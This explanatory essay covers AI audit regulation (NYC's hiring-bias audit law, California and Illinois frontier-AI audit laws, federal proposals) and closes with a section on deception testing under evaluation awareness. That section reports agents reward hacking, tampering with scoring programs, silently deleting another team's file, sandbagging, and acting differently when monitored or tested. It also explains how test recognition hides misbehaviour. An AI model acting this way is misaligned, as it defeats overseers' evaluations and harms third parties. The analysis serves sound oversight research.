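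The 95% of employers with no posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. They may not use a tool of this kind, may have decided that their tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may never have heard of the law. Some may have an audit that they are hiding or that is on a web page nobody could find, and they may send their notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law, because they don't know whom it covers. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for shops or warehouses.

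Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers post good results and withhold bad ones, though the tools may really be that fair. In a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Lawyers may have advised employers not to post their audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, assuming the top penalty every day, while a federal discrimination case can cost far more. Posting an impact ratio of 0.6 gives plaintiffs evidence for such a case. An employer with a bad result therefore risks less by breaking the audit law than by obeying it.

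### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, because one report can cover several tools or jobs.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' much lower figure, since an audit may contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. Of the individual breakdowns (by sex, by race, or by both together), 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a breakdown by sex alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern. Chance will produce some low ratios when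 the groups are small, so 53% is not an estimate of how many tools are biased. The figure does suggest that employers sometimes publish unflattering numbers, and that concealment is only part of the problem.

Missing data is a bigger one. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. DCWP forbids auditors to fill the gap by inferring people's demographics. Gerchick and colleagues instead worked out how far the unknown applicants could move each ratio. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ applicants are unknown, then

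$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose another 20 applicants in the earlier example had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 120 women, and the ratio for women would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If it advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases.

Where audits disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case, as Gerchick and colleagues concede that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, a more sensible figure that includes ratios already below 0.8 as published.

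Some audits had no connection with real applicants. An auditor may use test data when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports did. In at least one, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit didn't test the hiring software. In another, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate. DCWP deliberately set no requirements for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop.

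An auditor using real hiring data can pool records from many employers, so a company's posted audit may contain little or nothing from its own hiring. Several employers that used the same vendor's tools appear to have posted results from the same analysis. Impact ratios above 1 appeared in 54% of the audits, which is impossible under the city's definition because it compares each group with the one selected at the highest rate.

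Vendors and auditors still presented these documents as proof of fairness. One audit that used only test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. Another vendor announced that its audit had ensured no bias influenced its screening features, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

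Critics call this audit washing, which means using an audit to make a system look fair or accountable when the audit could not have shown that it was. It resembles isomorphic mimicry, except that a company may not need to intend it. An employer can buy a lawful audit in good faith, post it, and still leave applicants with a false impression.

### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. DCWP's staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.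 Because the documents were public, the department could have found more problems without new legal powers.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of how employers behaved. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The department also asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know.

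In the same testimony, Mayuga said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to make up for this. She described its approach as "education-first".

Some of this changed in 2026. DCWP had accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints, staff training, written procedures, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, where he ran consumer protection. In October he set out an AI strategy that relies heavily on enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, reports that the mayor has given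 DCWP more money and staff and that the agency has a new Research and Analytics Division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

The audit requirement seems unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's web page on the law, still offered the 2021 statute, the rule and the 2023 FAQ. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and DLA Piper cited none when it warned about fines in January 2026. More staff should catch more missing or defective audits, but they can't make an employer fix a biased tool because the law doesn't require it.

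### Bad law or bad instrument?

Defenders of the law can fairly say that first attempts are often weak and that this one still produced useful data. Before it, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups. Gerchick and colleagues could expose random scores and impossible ratios only because employers had to publish numbers, and their dataset is now open to other researchers. The law also created an auditing trade, with 11 firms in their collection. Some of those firms have an interest in stronger enforcement. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, one of the most common auditors, Timko and Schmidt tell employers to prepare for it.

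Wright and colleagues criticise the law but think its most useful effect may be to make employers examine what their tools do. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. That is only one company, and nobody knows whether its applicants are better off. The recruiters may be more biased than the software they replaced, and no law requires an audit of them.

The existence of an auditing trade is weaker evidence of success. Employers and vendors choose their own auditors, and no licensing system stops them from shopping for a lenient one. Air pollution research cited by Wright and colleagues has found false data from both regulated firms and the third-party auditors who checked them. Financial auditing is an obvious model for this trade, but in policy-transfer terms New York's borrowing is incomplete. Financial auditors have to reach a conclusion about the accounts,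 whereas New York's rule requires only a table of numbers.

Much of the failure comes from choices that a legislature could make differently. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the tools by their purpose, so that an employer can't avoid the law by saying it gives a score little weight. They also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and the regulator to publish all audits in one place. They also want auditors to report how missing data could change the results. These changes require no new techniques, but the regulator would need enough staff to read what it receives.

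Other difficulties would remain even if the law were well written and well enforced. Someone has to choose the measure, as in the COMPAS dispute, and a tool that looks fair at the median may look unfair at the cut-off. Groups of 17 people are too small to produce stable ratios in a single year. Many applicants will not disclose their race and sex, sometimes for good reason. An audit of one tool also does not cover what happens when an applicant passes through several tools and then meets a manager. Finally, auditors need data and access that vendors control, and interviews in the companion study found that auditors often struggled to get them.

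Bias audits are still useful despite these limits, though they are only partial. Hiring suits the method fairly well, since employers make thousands of similar decisions, record them, and can compare the results by group. Local Law 144 is therefore weak evidence against bias audits in general, but much stronger evidence against requiring an audit without deciding who must have one, what happens after a bad result, and who will check compliance.

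The incentive to hide a bad result is harder to remove. If a legislature barred the use of published audits against employers in court, employers would probably publish more of them, but rejected applicants would lose some of their best evidence. Filing audits confidentially with a regulator would avoid that trade-off only if the regulator acted on them. In its first two years of enforcing the law, DCWP missed most of the problems in audits that were already public.

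## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

A third-party audit is an assessment by a body independent of the company assessed. New York's poor results with such audits have not deterred other legislatures. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest frontier developers, California has written rules for AI auditors, and members of Congress have proposed licensing them. These schemes also use the term "audit", but they borrow more from accounting. The auditor mainly checks whether a company has the controls it should have and follows them, rather than comparing how a tool treats men and women, as New York's audits do.

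### From airline bookings to frontier models

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis of a bill on AI auditors, traces the idea to airline bookings. In the 1980s American Airlines extended its booking program to other airlines, and an audit found that the program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. During a congressional investigation, the company's president defended this preference as the competitive reason for building the system. New regulations eventually addressed the bias.

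The analysis covers COMPAS and then a tool that Twitter introduced in 2020 to crop photos around faces. Users noticed that the tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed this. The analysis then covers proposals for independent bodies to test frontier models.

Auditing frontier developers is harder than auditing the older cases, where outsiders could see the problem in the system's output, such as a list of flights, a set of scores or a cropped photo. A frontier developer might test a model for help with biological weapons, get a worrying result and decide that its safeguards are good enough. The model's everyday answers would reveal neither the result nor the decision, so an auditor would learn of them only if the company opened its records.

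### The audits California left out

California legislators have tried several times to require that kind of access. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers' safety frameworks, required a yearly independent audit. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary to judge whether the developer followed its own safety protocol, and the state attorney general would have received the results. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law.

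Legislators also removed audit requirements from SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and SB 503, a bill on biased AI in health care. AB 1064, on children's use of companion chatbots, also lost its audit requirement before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By July 2026, no California bill requiring independent AI audits had become law. Only one of these four bills dealt with frontier models, so the resistance probably had more to do with auditing than with frontier risk.

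The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, in a letter that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wrote that it lacked comprehensive audit standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources for such complex work. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules about who may audit, what standards auditors must apply and how to keep them independent and accountable.

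That conclusion is generous to the trade groups. When SB 813 proposed a state commission to write the standards, TechNet opposed it because other states were developing different frameworks. The Chamber opposed it unless legislators amended it, arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. Both points are reasonable. The Chamber preferred standards from established organisations, which bring together thousands of experts but, by the Chamber's own account, take many years to write them.

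### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, as Fox-Sowell reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Both laws regulate auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

The July version of SB 813 would have had its commission write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly amended the bill three times in August. The final version has no commission. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and the final version 39 to 0.

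Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for choosing these organizations and procedures for suspending them. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

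SB 813 expressly lets developers operate without a verifier or an audit, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers do benefit from taking part, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

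AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, which must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, no one may sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must submit their procedures and explain the basis for any claims about accuracy. They can't evaluate their own work, or assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a significant role there in the subject of the audit. They also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards.

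The auditor's report must state the results, whether the company followed its own safety protocols, and what the auditor could not assess. The report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The agency does not examine auditors' competence before they register. Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove that auditor from the registry.

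The law has a special rule for licensed accountants, who satisfy its independence requirements, and most of its requirements for reports, by following their own profession's standards. The July amendments to SB 813 had already introduced accounting terms such as "operational effectiveness" and "internal controls", and both laws kept "internal controls" in their definitions of an audit. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative isomorphism, because a profession has helped shape a new field around its established idea of an audit.

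### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois went further with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, describes the act's requirement for a yearly independent audit as the first of its kind in the United States.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. It applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies. A company that kept all its models below the computing threshold would not need an audit, however capable those models were.

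The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. The developer must publish a framework, follow it, report on new models and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Act's threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The audit report must describe any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it.

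Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can make them read these materials on its premises, restrict their notes and bind them to confidentiality. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. This is a sensible way to handle safety results that are dangerous to publish, but it means the officials who enforce the law normally see the same redacted report as everyone else.

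Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act.

The Illinois Act requires a developer's framework to explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but its audit provisions don't require auditors to judge whether that approach is good enough. If a framework required tests for dangerous hacking skills once a year, and the developer ran them on schedule while releasing a stronger model every two months, an auditor could find full compliance.

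### Proposals in Congress

Federal proposals have tried to close that gap. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act. According to the California committee, a federal centre would license independent verification organisations, receive their results and refer problems to the Attorney General. Large developers would have to use a licensed verifier twice a year, which would judge the adequacy of a developer's framework as well as its compliance. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft expands on the Illinois audit and gives verifiers a liability shield. The shield could draw more firms into the business, but it would also weaken one of their reasons to be careful.

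Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising federal proposal so far, because licensed verifiers would assess whether a framework is adequate and Congress would not have to write technical standards into law. The version that PolicyRisk's *HR9925* summarises requires checks at least every six months for very large developers, with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

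The organisation Fathom promotes the verifier model and sponsored SB 813. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom member writes that the organisation's staff developed the model a decade ago and that it is now moving from the states to Congress. Governance templates often transfer through a persistent advocate, and such transfer is weak evidence of their quality. The advocate has more to gain from adoption than from finding out whether the template works, and no government has yet run the verifier model for long enough to tell.

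Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two more bills have been introduced. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced AI and could block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has changed its position on compulsory audits. In 2024 it expected third-party testing to eventually become a legal requirement, but thought it was not yet obvious what would be appropriate. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold, with the power to block the release of models that fail. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give an independent evaluator the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and a chance to question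 staff. The evaluator would then publish a review saying where it disagreed with the developer, and the developer could generally not restrict what the review said, except to protect confidential information.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today.

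Advocacy groups want more oversight than the companies do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed a September letter to Senate leaders with groups that rarely work on the same issues, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for government to set the safety standards. The letter is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement, because a consumer group and an organisation worried about extinction can both want an auditor to see the same files for different reasons.

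| | New York hiring law | California's two laws | Illinois | Federal drafts, June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company have an audit? | Yes, yearly | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Yes, every six months |
| What does the auditor report? | Selection rates by group | State of the company's controls | Compliance with the law and the company's framework | Compliance and adequacy of the framework |
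| Who checks the auditor's credentials? | Nobody | State registry, plus optional designation | The developer that hires the auditor | Federal licensing body |
| Who gets the result? | Public, as a summary | The company | Public and state, with redactions | Federal regulator (June draft) |

### What an auditor can see and conclude

Laws can use the word "audit" for very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves.

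At AAL-1, the highest level reached in current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole organisation. At the two highest levels they assume still less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

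If a developer says its safeguards stop people from getting help with a biological weapon, an AAL-1 auditor might test those safeguards and read documents the company supplies. An AAL-2 auditor might also see internal records or interview staff, and discover that engineers had raised doubts. Neither auditor could rule out that a determined company had hidden the worst results, so even AAL-2, the level Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach next, is weaker than the word "audit" may suggest to the public.

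A New York bias auditor needs far less information than a frontier AI auditor, because anyone with the selection counts can calculate the impact ratios without examining the software. Even so, New York auditors often struggled to get those counts. A frontier auditor may need model internals, training details, governance records and interviews, all of which a developer has stronger reasons to protect. Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site review under strict nondisclosure agreements, or using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. When developers currently give outsiders private access, the terms are usually set in individual contracts that the public can't see, and the developer has substantial influence over what the assessors examine and publish.

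Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. Auditing only its products would be too narrow, because a company can cause harm with a model that it uses only internally. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. An annual audit, as in New York and Illinois, could therefore be out of date for much of the year. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, withdraw the finding if those conditions stop holding, and add reviews after major releases or incidents.

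Illinois's access rules could support something close to AAL-2, at least for documents. Whether they do will depend on how developers interpret "reasonably necessary".

### Who audits, and who pays

Audited companies normally choose and pay their auditors. SB 813 and the Illinois law both forbid payments that depend on the result, and Illinois also bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. These rules stop an obvious bribe but don't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again next year. That hope may matter more for frontier models than for hiring software, because so few developers are large enough to need an audit that an auditor who loses one client may lose a large share of the market.

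Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In its June proposal, Anthropic suggests government money or a pooled fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. Neither state adopted any such measure.

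Qualified auditors are also scarce. Illinois requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and many of those experts presumably work for the developers or used to. Accounting firms could quickly supply more auditors, who know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures but not necessarily whether a test for dangerous capabilities is sound. Having more firms would not be enough to ensure good audits, since New York had a choice of auditors and many of its audits were still poor.

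Someone also has to supervise the auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registration scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Under the enacted law, registration fees can cover the costs, but the legislature still has to appropriate the money.

### Whether audits can start without standards

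The trade groups' complaint that there are no standards is fairly weak against the Illinois audit, which checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised. An auditor can check that against the developer's own framework. The complaint is much stronger against the federal drafts, which would have auditors judge whether the tests were adequate. That is the more useful question, but answering it requires an outside standard, and there is little agreement about what that standard would be for loss of control.

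Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI auditors don't yet, so the first auditors' practices may end up defining the phrase. AB 1405 allows for this gap by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

Supporters reply that waiting is also risky. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the California committee that there are no consistent requirements for safety testing and no reliable standards for who is qualified to do it, and that both gaps become harder to defend as AI systems grow more capable. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to find out what works is to build a prototype regime and gather evidence. That is a good reason to start early with modest audits, but not to treat the first ones as proof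 of safety. Publishing a summary with the words "substantially complied" will encourage people to treat them that way.

### What was carried over

Illinois's law fixes several faults in New York's. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, so officials should know which companies the audit duty covers. The auditor must reach a conclusion, and the attorney general receives the redacted report instead of having to find it on company websites. The fines are also higher, although $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

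The features that make accounting audits credible have transferred less completely. After accounting scandals in the early 2000s, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for frontier AI. California's registry could become one, but for now the agency investigates when someone complains and has no duty to inspect auditors' work. New York also relied on complaints. Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, while California registers auditors but does not require audits, so each is what policy-transfer research calls an incomplete transfer. A company can satisfy both states without anyone in government judging whether its auditor was competent.

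These laws also don't require the auditor to measure harm, even as crudely as the impact ratio does. An auditor who confirms that a company ran its tests is relying on those tests, which may be unreliable if the model can tell it is being tested.

Companies may have to hire auditors before any of the supervision of auditors exists. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. California's criteria for verifiers are due a year after that, and its registry is due a year later.

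## Testing for deception when a model may recognise the test

An auditor who confirms that a developer ran its safety tests still needs those tests to reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use. Fairness auditors can mostly assume they do, since a hiring tool processes an auditor's spreadsheet exactly as it processes an employer's. Evaluators testing for deception can still use part of the bias audit's method, running a system many times and counting how often it misbehaves, but the count may mean little if the system behaves differently during tests.

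### Counting how often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of its tests of AI models, on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking in agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Reward hacking means getting a good result through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

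*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

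Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which a model cheats in each of 25 scenarios, then averages those shares. Across the 20 models, the average ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 4.1% and Grok 4.7 averaged 50.9%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon averaged only 8.0%, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its behaviour.

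This testing is close to a bias audit, with models in place of groups of applicants. In some ways it is better than the New York version. The same outside body tests every model on the same scenarios and publishes every result, so no developer can choose a lenient auditor or hide a bad result. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, though this means outsiders can't check whether the scenarios are any good.

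A cheating rate only partly measures deception. An agent that tampers with a scoring program makes the evaluator falsely believe that the agent did the work, but an agent that openly breaks a rule deceives nobody.

Small samples also make rare misbehaviour hard to rule out. If a model misbehaves in a proportion $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. An evaluator who sees 300 clean runs can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, a model that handles a million tasks a day could still misbehave almost 10,000 times daily.

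The rate also depends on the test conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing. An evaluator who tests agents only one at a time would badly underestimate how often they cheat in teams.

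*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. AISI ran five OpenAI and Anthropic models 475 times each on hacking tasks, and the models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to a Chinese account by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. Some models searched the internet for existing solutions or attacked systems outside the task. AISI staff asked the models whether they had cheated and read their written reasoning, but neither method caught every case.

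Evaluators can deal with much of this by testing under more varied conditions and checking the transcripts by hand, but these methods don't help when the test itself changes the model's behaviour.

### How often models suspect a test

A model that recognises it may be in a test can say so in its answer or written reasoning, or this evaluation awareness may show up only in its internal activity. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that stated awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

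AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases, the highest recent figure.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews the transcript of each automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

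Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, so these figures are relevant to the Gray Swan results. The 96% does not apply directly to Fable's 4.1% cheating rate, because Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks that may look less like tests. But a low cheating rate is less reassuring for a model that so often suspects an alignment test.

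### Suspecting a test and acting on it

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but should act as if the consequences may be real. Cheema calls this aim evaluation invariance, meaning that behaviour stays the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Test results for an invariant model would be sound even if it recognised every test.

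Some evidence suggests that current models fall short of this. Bengio and colleagues noted that some models have scored lower when told that a high score would bring restrictions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI's December research also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. The 43% figure also supports this, because the judge counts only cases where awareness shaped a choice. But cheema objects that the wording makes the figure hard to interpret, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

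Even people with unusually good access disagree about the size of the effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. A regulator who saw only the improved scores could not tell whether training or test awareness explained them.

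A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which evaluators told a model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet and it broke into real systems. Tests can overstate the danger, just as a person might do things in a flight simulator that they would never do in an aircraft. But the same behaviour can cause real harm if the model is wrong about being in a simulation.

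### What test results could hide

Suppose that a model recognises 96% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. In 1,000 tests, it recognises 960 and misbehaves in 4 of the remaining 40. Its rate of misbehaviour is 0.4% in testing but 10% with customers, which is 25 times as high.

This is an illustration, since AISI's 96% counts cases in which the model considered a test possible and doesn't show that it then behaved better. With the same assumptions, the gap grows quickly as recognition improves:

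| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate the tests show | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 96% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10% |

The table also assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it sometimes does, then

$$\text{test rate} = (1-a)\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{real rate} = (1-f)\,r$$

where $a$ is the share of tests that the model takes for tests, $f$ is the share of real situations that it takes for tests, and $r$ is how often it misbehaves when it suspects nothing. If $a$ and $f$ are both 96%, the two rates are equal and the test is accurate. A model that suspected a test everywhere would be easy to evaluate, at least until it stopped being suspicious. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests and real use apart, and a high rate of suspicion during tests doesn't establish that by itself.

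An evaluator could try to correct for recognition by dividing the test rate by $1-a$, where $a$ is the share of tests the model recognises. The result is very sensitive to $a$. A test rate of 0.4% implies a hidden rate of 4% if the model recognises 90% of tests, 10% if it recognises 96%, and 20% if it recognises 98%. The result also depends on very few failures. Four failures in 40 unrecognised tests are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

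New York's bias audits have a milder version of this problem, because auditors know how many applicants have missing data. An evaluator may not know how many tests a model recognised without saying so, which makes $a$ itself an estimate. A law that adapted New York's published audit summary to deception tests could at least require developers to report how often the model suspected a test, and to give separate results for the runs where it did and didn't.

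### Volkswagen's defeat device

Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a defeat device, software that weakens emission controls in normal driving. The software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect laboratory tests, and ran the controls fully during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

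In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. Laboratory tests had missed this for years. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars. It admitted the truth only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

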